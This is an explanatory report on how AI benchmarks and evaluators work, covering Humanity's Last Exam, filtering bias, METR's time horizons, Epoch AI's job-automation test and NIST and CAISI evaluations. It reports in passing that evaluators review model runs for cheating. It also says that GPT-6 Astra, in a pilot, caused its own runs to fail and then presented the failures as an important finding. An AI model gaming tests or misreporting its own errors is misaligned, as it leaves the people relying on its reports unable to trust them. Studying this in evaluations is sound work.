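The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI wanted a test that the leading models of 2024 would fail, so they invited experts around the world to submit questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the resulting exam. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam.

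The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. The prizes averaged only $200 per published question, so the chance of co-authorship was probably a large part of the attraction.

Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models could not solve it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve their questions, and about 6,000 remained. From these, the organisers and expert reviewers chose 2,500 for the public exam and kept a separate private set. Reviewers graded submissions against a rubric but, unlike GPQA's validators, did not have to solve them.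 This helps explain the wrong chemistry and biology answers that FutureHouse later found.

When Phan and colleagues' exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on another reasoning test, reports a top score of about 38% on the exam's public leaderboard in February 2026. By August, Artificial Analysis had recorded 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. The table compares scores on the exam and on GPQA Diamond. The first four exam scores come from its makers and the last two from Artificial Analysis, while the Diamond scores come from Vals AI.

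| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.3% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 73.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.4% | 54.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.5% |

The score rose by less than 8 points on Diamond and by 30 on the exam from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, so the exam still showed progress between generations of models after Diamond had nearly stopped doing so. Neither test separates the last two models.

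Scores from different leaderboards may not be comparable. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that the official ranking focuses on models without tools such as web search, and that other rankings mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part.

Phan and colleagues have scaled back their claims about the exam. In the preprint, they called it "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". In the *Nature* article, they dropped that phrase and shortened the name to HLE. They added that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with fixed answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research.

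### The bias from keeping only what models fail

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low launch scores were "partially by design". If a test consists of questions that some models have already failed, those models will score low on it, however capable they are. This would matter less if it lowered every model's score equally, but it lowers scores more for the models used to filter the questions.

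*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) explains why. Suppose four models attempt each question and the makers keep it if fewer than half solve it. Model A's result matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the question. The question is then removed if A solves it and kept if A fails. So including A in the filter can only lower its score on the finished test or leave it unchanged.

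Li estimated this penalty using stored results on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and randomly drawn panels of voting models. A model lost 4.07 points by voting on a panel of eight and 0.39 on a panel of 96. When four of the eight voting models came from one family, non-voting models in that family also lost points, scoring 0.66 lower than they would have with a more mixed panel.

Filtering can also change how models rank. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to remove easy items from four language tests. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest filter. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that some of these changes may be noise, since models that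 are close to guessing will be ranked partly by luck. The filters also disproportionately kept items on which human annotators had disagreed.

The evidence from published benchmarks is more reassuring. Li compared three filtered coding tests, including BigCodeBench-Hard, which was filtered by model results, with the larger sets they came from and found no pair of models whose order clearly reversed. Li did find 36 clear reversals on the older MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro. In every case, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2, and four of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro came from the Llama 2 family. People also reviewed the questions after the filtering, so Li can't say whether the filter or the review caused the reversals.

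Li did not study Humanity's Last Exam, but the same reasoning applies. If a model used in the filter and one that was not scored a few points apart at launch, the filter itself could have caused the gap. The exam's makers chose not to filter more aggressively, and they warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. The bias matters much less for a rise from 25% to 55%. Li recommends that benchmark makers name the models used in the filter, keep those models' item-level results and report their scores separately.

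### Whether too few experts can write hard questions

Some economists expect tests like these to run short of writers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how much an item helps to distinguish the best systems:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal and falls as the item becomes too easy or too hard. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the item has leaked or how much developers have tuned their models to it.

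As models improve, benchmark makers need harder items. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few people combine deep expertise, a sense of how models fail, and the skill to write a fair question. They add that a private maker will spend too little on a good test because it gets only part of the test's value to society.

Their evidence for this scarcity comes from pay on micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Harder work therefore pays better, but the data do not separate pay for writing benchmark items from pay for other work, or show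 that costs rise at an increasing rate. Esposito also has an interest in the conclusion, since Tech Policy Press' profile *Mark Esposito* lists him as micro1's chief economist.

Humanity's Last Exam supports only part of the argument. It received about 13,000 questions that models could not answer, so difficult questions were easier to get than correct, well-checked ones. The formula also implies that the best questions are near the models' level, and these need not be the hardest. Most of the exam was too hard at launch to distinguish between models, and it became more informative as scores approached 50%.

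Makers of tests that don't use questions and answers can raise the difficulty in other ways. In MirrorCode, they choose a larger program for the model to rebuild. Tom Adamczewski describes targets ranging from simple utilities to programming languages with about 100,000 lines of code. The correct output comes from running the original program, so nobody has to write an answer key. He was mainly short of engineers, who are easier to find than the rare experts in Esposito and Zhang's model. Epoch AI's furniture trial needed even less expertise, since ordinary people could match the parts to the manual.

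Epoch AI builds FrontierMath: Open Problems from unsolved research problems, which must also be interesting and checkable by a program. Suitable problems are scarce here too. Burnham says the bottleneck is coming up with them, and that AI systems aren't very good at it. He reviews every problem himself, which limits how fast they can be added. GDPval also depends on experts, mainly for grading.

Esposito and Zhang's argument therefore holds best for specialist questions with fixed answers, the format that universities have used most. Even for these questions, a benchmark maker with a limited budget may gain more by paying experts to check questions than by paying for harder ones.

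### Money, time and upkeep

Open collaboration gave Humanity's Last Exam a breadth that few companies could match from their own staff, but it also reduced the number of independent critics. The exam's co-authors include Anka Reuel and Max Lamparth, two of the six people who wrote the BetterBench paper, and Tejal Patwardhan, who led the paper on OpenAI's GDPval. Submitting one question hardly compromises anyone, but an editor looking for reviewers with no ties to the exam would have to avoid a thousand specialists.

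Academic publication is slow compared with AI progress. *Nature* received the manuscript in May 2025, accepted it in November and published it in late January 2026. The article still describes the accuracy of current models as very low, though the best score was about 38% within weeks of publication. The preprint had made the exam available a year before publication, so people relied on it long before reviewers had approved the paper. FutureHouse reported the faulty answers in July 2025, while *Nature* was still considering the manuscript.

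Universities also depend on developers for access to models, especially unreleased ones. Running closed models costs money unless the developer donates credits, and a team that relies on them has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

Researchers have less reason to maintain a benchmark once they have published the paper on it. Reuel and colleagues scored maintenance on whether developers kept the code working, accepted fault reports and named a contact. The 24 benchmarks averaged 9.6 points, just below the level that counts as reasonably good, and the 16 for general-purpose models averaged 9.1. They blame limited knowledge of good practice more than bad intentions, and note that some repairs, such as adding a contact, take little time.

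The Humanity's Last Exam team kept working on the test after release. They invited the public to report faults, and their preprint now credits contributors to an updated version, HLE-Rolling. Other teams may have more reason to do such work now that NeurIPS accepts papers that audit or redesign existing benchmarks, though correcting a few dozen answers each year is still unlikely to lead to a publication.

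## Tests built by independent evaluation organisations

Independent evaluators keep running a test after its launch because testing models is their main work. They write some tests, borrow others, run new models on them and publish the results. They need money and access to models, and some of both comes from the developers they rank.

Epoch AI, METR and the ARC Prize Foundation are nonprofits. METR focuses on how well models work on their own and how much they speed up AI research. ARC Prize builds the ARC-AGI puzzles and verifies developers' scores on them. Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and Arena are companies. Arena runs the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by votes from people who compare two anonymous answers.

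### Donors and contracts at the nonprofits

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The published amounts total about $50 million since June 2022, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its October 2026 grant alone was $22.7 million. Coefficient Giving is probably the only donor Epoch AI could not manage without.

Epoch AI also does contract work, including for companies whose models it ranks. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. In 2026 it audited the data in its math benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI, and tested a Google DeepMind math system on the same benchmark. Other clients include the European Union's AI Office and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and puts any profit into its public research. It doesn't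 publish what each client paid, so outsiders can't work out how much of its income comes from developers.

Epoch AI's safeguards against conflicts of interest are mostly questions that staff ask before accepting a partner, such as whether the results will be public and whether it will keep full editorial control. It allows exceptions to publication, for instance when advising governments on sensitive subjects. It also promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. After criticism of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* added commitments to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them.

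Epoch AI also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that the gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. It holds these stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, but doesn't name the companies or say how much it has invested, so readers can't check whether it owns shares in a company whose models it ranks.

METR, which asks for donations on its website, was not paid for one of its most recent evaluations. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, using API access (a connection to the model on Anthropic's servers), a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at the company. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which discloses this arrangement at the top. METR rates Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with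 checkable results. An unpaid evaluator could still lose access to a developer's next model if it reports an unwelcome finding.

### What the companies publish

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the weight of each test, so readers can see how much the index depends on the company's own choices. Private tests make up 60% of the index, and three tests with the company's initials in their names make up 35%. Each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a science test, is worth about 0.21 index points, compared with 0.01 for each question in HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam.

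Vals AI focuses on work such as finance, law and software. According to its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, the company runs all its own evaluations and creates many of the tests. Besides free rankings, its website has a product called Vals Smith, reports on particular AI applications and a section for governments.

In October 2026 Vals AI announced a ranking of web search tools with four search companies, Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily, as partners. The ranking includes the partners' own products. As a safeguard, Vals AI changes only the search tool and keeps the model, the harness and the private legal and finance tasks the same. This prevents a partner from getting easier conditions than its rivals, but partners could still influence which kinds of search the test covers. The announcement on Vals AI's home page doesn't mention whether the partners pay.

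Arena began as a university research project and later raised venture capital. Its investors expect a return, and the developers whose models it ranks are obvious customers. These developers can also test unreleased models on Arena privately, which gives them some influence over which results the public sees.

Evaluation companies also get models early. Vals AI posted its results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google gave only partners access that day and released the model to the public on October 13. An evaluator with early access can publish while interest is highest, so developers can use early access to reward evaluators without paying them.

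Independent rankings can also differ. In early October, Gemini 4 Argon led the Vals Index with 68.9%, almost six points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch AI's merged index that month, Astra led Argon by 169 to 166. The evaluators had chosen different tests, so both rankings could be right. A developer launching a model can quote whichever independent result is more favourable.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

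Most tests in these rankings use tasks that a program or another model can grade. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tried a more laborious method, testing whether models could do its employees' work. Its researcher Anson Ho had first tried this in February with tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

Mantell and Stewart write that the larger test in October had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI then graded the work by hand against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet.

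Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so this score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. Someone would have had to find the mistakes in the work, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece.

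A test with fixed answers would probably miss these errors. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, but still made a chart too cluttered to read easily.

On November 17, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's merged index. However, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss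 the main findings.

The 17-point gap would matter to an employer choosing between the two models, but the employer could not have learned of it from the merged index. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This supports grading by hand, because a cheaper model judge might have approved the work that Epoch AI's staff rejected.

However, the October test had only 11 tasks, so gaps of about 62 points on three of them could alone produce the average lead of 17 points. With only one attempt per task, a model had no chance to recover from a bad early decision. Anyone choosing between the two models should repeat the comparison on their own work.

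Epoch AI wrote the benchmark's tasks, set the standard and graded the results. Its staff know better than anyone what it would accept, but they may be strict when grading work that could replace their own. Another organisation might also prefer a chart that Epoch AI found cluttered. Because the tasks come from one small research organisation, the scores don't show how well AI would do the work of accountants or nurses. Other employers could copy the method but would need to write their own rubrics.

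The finding that models failed every task also depends partly on which tasks Epoch AI kept. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test hard but hides progress from anyone who looks only at the number of tasks passed.

The Remote Labor Index uses a similar method on a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and audio. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human graders compare a model's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Later scores were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the improvement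 may not be entirely due to the models themselves.

### METR's time horizon

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, because 80% on an easy test may take less ability than 20% on a hard one. In March 2025, METR proposed human working time as a common unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, co-written by David Rein, who had earlier helped build GPQA. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

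METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to estimate it.

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the models. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.
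2. METR adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

In simple notation, the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

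P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Fitting the curve gives h, the 50% horizon, and β, which controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is one half.

METR's estimate of h for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. If β were 0.6, for example, the predicted chance of success on a task twice as long, about four and a half hours, would be 35%. The chance would reach 80% only for tasks that take a person about 28 minutes or less. The 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, is therefore more useful to a buyer who needs dependable work. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

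A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time people take, so it doesn't show how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

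METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day.

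The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models, but outside that range the assumption held fairly well. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model may seem to improve suddenly as it passes through the range of 2 to 30 minutes.

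The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with this uncertainty included in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 could then mean a horizon anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

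METR also counts only people's successful attempts, which makes a task that many people fail look easier than it is. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well. For now, the measure is better evidence of the pace of progress than of the length of tasks a given model can do.

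### When models outgrew the tasks

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it still needed to raise the limit of what the tasks could measure. A month later, its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the number literally. The set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. With so few failures on long tasks, there was little data for estimating the limit of the model's ability.

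That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the pace METR has measured recently. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

On November 20 METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are now doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. According to Cotra, they doubled a little less than twice a year from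 2019 through 2025, which is less than fourfold a year.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, METR's researchers can't leave test design to the models they are testing. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

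METR is also trying a measure with no fixed ceiling. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of comparison still works when both models are very capable, as long as the script can be improved further. But each comparison needs a new group of skilled people, and a single task can't show whether the speed-up applies to other research.

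### How far the evaluators are independent

In response to doubts about its income from developers, Epoch AI says it works mainly on donations and insists on control over what it publishes. Its staff also disagree about whether AI progress is good for the world, and it takes no position on policy. These are reasonable safeguards, and its November test placed OpenAI well behind Anthropic, both past clients. But the safeguards are only Epoch AI's promises about itself, and it has done at least three projects for OpenAI. Publishing the value of each contract would let readers judge the risk.

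Access is a harder problem for METR, because its work matters most before a release. Once a model is public, anyone can pay to use it, so a developer that refuses early access can only delay an ordinary test. But developers can still keep outsiders away from models they use only internally. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon whenever the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. This policy keeps METR from publishing only the results that suit a developer, but it can't make the developer cooperate. Deeper access can also mean more secrecy. Newsroom America reports that METR's November study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress came out heavily redacted.

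Independent evaluators have small staffs, which leaves gaps in their published results that readers could mistake for deliberate omissions. Measuring a model's time horizon takes METR about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to repair broken tasks and review suspected cheating. By mid-2026, METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

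Evaluators also check other people's benchmarks more often than outsiders check theirs. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in one batch in October. It approved one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Epoch AI makes benchmarks that compete with those it reviews, so it has a conflict of interest here too. METR and Epoch AI are natural critics of each other, but they built MirrorCode together, and Epoch AI lists METR as a past client.

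Outside checks therefore depend on volunteers and on what the evaluators publish. METR releases its analysis code and data, which made ErnestScribbler's reanalysis possible. It also publishes corrections, including one in March 2026 for a curve-fitting mistake. The private tasks of Artificial Analysis and Vals AI get less of this scrutiny.

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest still has to find something worth measuring. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. Raising a model's score is expensive, but how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful tests of the best models.

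Greg Burnham is more hopeful. On the Epoch AI podcast, he suggested finding the next test by spending half a day trying to get a model to do a task that someone wants done today. If the model still fails, the task can be made into a benchmark. Epoch AI found such tasks in its own office, although it had to grade the work by hand.

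## Public bodies, industry consortia and standards

Governments were comparing AI systems on common tests decades before chatbot rankings existed. NIST began its evaluations in the late 1960s with automatic fingerprint identification and has since run hundreds of them, covering thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered the government to use in place of "AI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

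### The common tests for speech and search

From the late 1980s NIST ran speech-recognition tests for DARPA, the military research agency that funded much of the field. The teams trained their systems on shared recordings. NIST then sent out recordings that none of them had heard, the teams returned transcripts, and NIST scored every entrant with the same formula:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

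S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words spoken. If someone says "the ship left port at nine" and the system writes "the ship left at night", it has deleted "port" and substituted "night" for "nine". Its error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

Search systems were harder to mark. In 1992 NIST started TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference), in which entrants searched a collection of several hundred thousand documents. Nobody could read the whole collection for each query, so NIST pooled the documents that entrants ranked highest, typically the top 100 from each system, and had a person judge only those. With 20 systems, that person would read at most 2,000 documents per query. Documents outside the pool counted as irrelevant, so a later system got no credit for finding a relevant document that the original entrants had missed. The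 narrow tests in SWE-bench have the same weakness, since they reject correct patches that nobody anticipated.

These evaluations had advantages that today's benchmarks mostly lack. DARPA paid for much of the research as well as the test, so teams had a strong reason to enter and to explain their methods afterwards. TREC barred entrants from using their results in advertising, which made a misleading score less useful. Marking a transcript required careful listening but no rare expertise. Each round used new material, which limited the damage from a leak.

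A public body can still provide neutral scoring and new test material. But it has much less influence over entrants, because the leading developers don't need its research funding and want scores they can advertise.

NIST is trying to revive this arrangement with AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests volunteered models on unseen data. Outside organisations supply each dataset and task, and so do most of the test design, while NIST runs and scores the tests in a closed environment. In its July road map, NIST (2026) foresees hundreds of tests, but the programme started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn that scores on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. The closed environment protects the data only if the model runs inside it, and developers of closed models usually keep them on their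 own servers.

### Institutes that write tests and institutes that run them

CAISI, the NIST centre that assesses advanced models, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), each write some of their own tests and borrow the rest. UK AISI has tested leading systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, it uses short tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks that a model must break into step by step.

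Inspect, a free software harness, may be UK AISI's most widely useful product. It comes with many public benchmarks, and CAISI uses Inspect's standard agent for some tests. Sharing a harness makes results easier to compare without requiring two governments to agree on the questions.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It buys much of the expertise it needs. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help evaluating dangerous capabilities, and Epoch AI lists it as a client.

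The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects such bodies in nine countries and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its July 2026 guidance for outside testers covers how to select and run existing tests, but not how to build new ones or interpret the results.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made the model look weak. The table shows seven of the nine.

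| Benchmark | Maker | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | CAISI, from Arizona State University's challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | ARC Prize | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI with SWE-bench's makers | 81% | 79% | 74% |
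| FrontierScience | OpenAI | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Academics | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | A student math contest | 96% | 95% | 96% |

According to DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was about two months old. The last four rows of the table are consistent with that claim. In the first three, V4 trails Opus by 14 to 17 points, and CAISI concluded that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

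Leaked answers could explain part of the difference, since PortBench is unpublished and ARC Prize keeps its semi-private set off the internet. But the first three tests also leave more room for models to differ. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. It also ran every agent with Inspect's standard agent software and fixed token budgets, which may suit some models better than others. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to check that the model was configured correctly.

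CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing called item response theory. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the model's chance of solving the task. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and rescaled the abilities so that an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula predicts success rates of about 75% for Opus and 93% for GPT-5.5.

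The single score depends on how CAISI groups the tests. Each domain has equal weight, so the one hacking benchmark counts for as much as the three math contests together. The formula also treats ability as one quantity, although a model can be strong in math and weak at hacking. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cautions that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed these methods. CAISI had 35 models to fit, far fewer than the thousands of students an exam board may have.

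This evaluation is a good argument for having a public tester write some of its own items. Without the two CAISI tests and the ARC Prize set, DeepSeek V4 would have looked about as capable as Opus. But CAISI is an American agency comparing American models with a Chinese one, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench for faulty items. The evaluation would be more convincing if another country's institute repeated it with its own unpublished tests.

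CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, have worked together in this way on cyber capabilities. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test with 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes tested the American closed models with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

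### NIST's guidance for testers

In January 2026 NIST issued a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and took comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and meant for technical staff who run tests. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The international network based its July guidance on this draft. A tester following both documents would work roughly as follows.

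1. Write down the purpose of the evaluation and define the ability to be measured, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Choose benchmarks that fit. This means reading sample items, checking that the difficulty suits the models, and looking for signs of contamination and saturation.
3. Fix the protocol, which covers the prompts, tools, budgets and scoring. It should allow fair comparison, resemble real use and stay affordable.
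4. Run the test, keep track of the results and look for technical faults.
5. Analyse the results and report them with enough detail for a reader to judge them.

The goals in the third step can conflict, for instance when a tester adjusts the prompts to find a model's upper limit. The network asks testers to use the same scoring for every model, but how much prompts and settings may differ depends on the purpose of the test.

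For the last step, NIST published a companion report, AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark scores. It analyses 22 models on GPQA Diamond and two other tests, using methods that in many cases estimate uncertainty more precisely than current practice.

NIST left some basic questions to commenters, such as when automated benchmarks are more useful than other kinds of evaluation and which of its practices testers already follow. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) provides evidence on how reliably AI agents perform. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, points out in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that insurers and certifiers may rely on test results without the technical knowledge to judge them.

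A tester could follow all five steps with a benchmark that a developer wrote, because the guidance sets standards for conduct and doesn't decide who should design the test. In August 2026, NIST addressed test design more directly in another draft, AI 200-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building evaluations around their own needs. That should help a hospital or a bank more than someone who wants a common ranking, because every organisation will end up with a different test.

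### MLCommons, where competitors agree on the rules

Companies can also write common rules without government involvement. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include Google, Nvidia and Intel, runs MLPerf, a family of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. In the training test, each entrant trains a specified model until it reaches a set accuracy, and the score is the time this takes. Without the accuracy target, a chip could gain speed by calculating less precisely.

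Working groups of MLCommons members draft the rules for its MLPerf benchmarks. They look for consensus first and vote if they can't reach it. In the "closed" division all entrants must use an equivalent model, so that the results compare computer systems, and in the "open" division they may change the model. Before MLCommons publishes a round of results, entrants examine one another's submissions and can file objections. A review committee settles these, and an entrant whose result breaks the rules has to correct or withdraw it. The first round of MLPerf's test for running models, in 2019, produced more than 600 measurements from 14 organisations.

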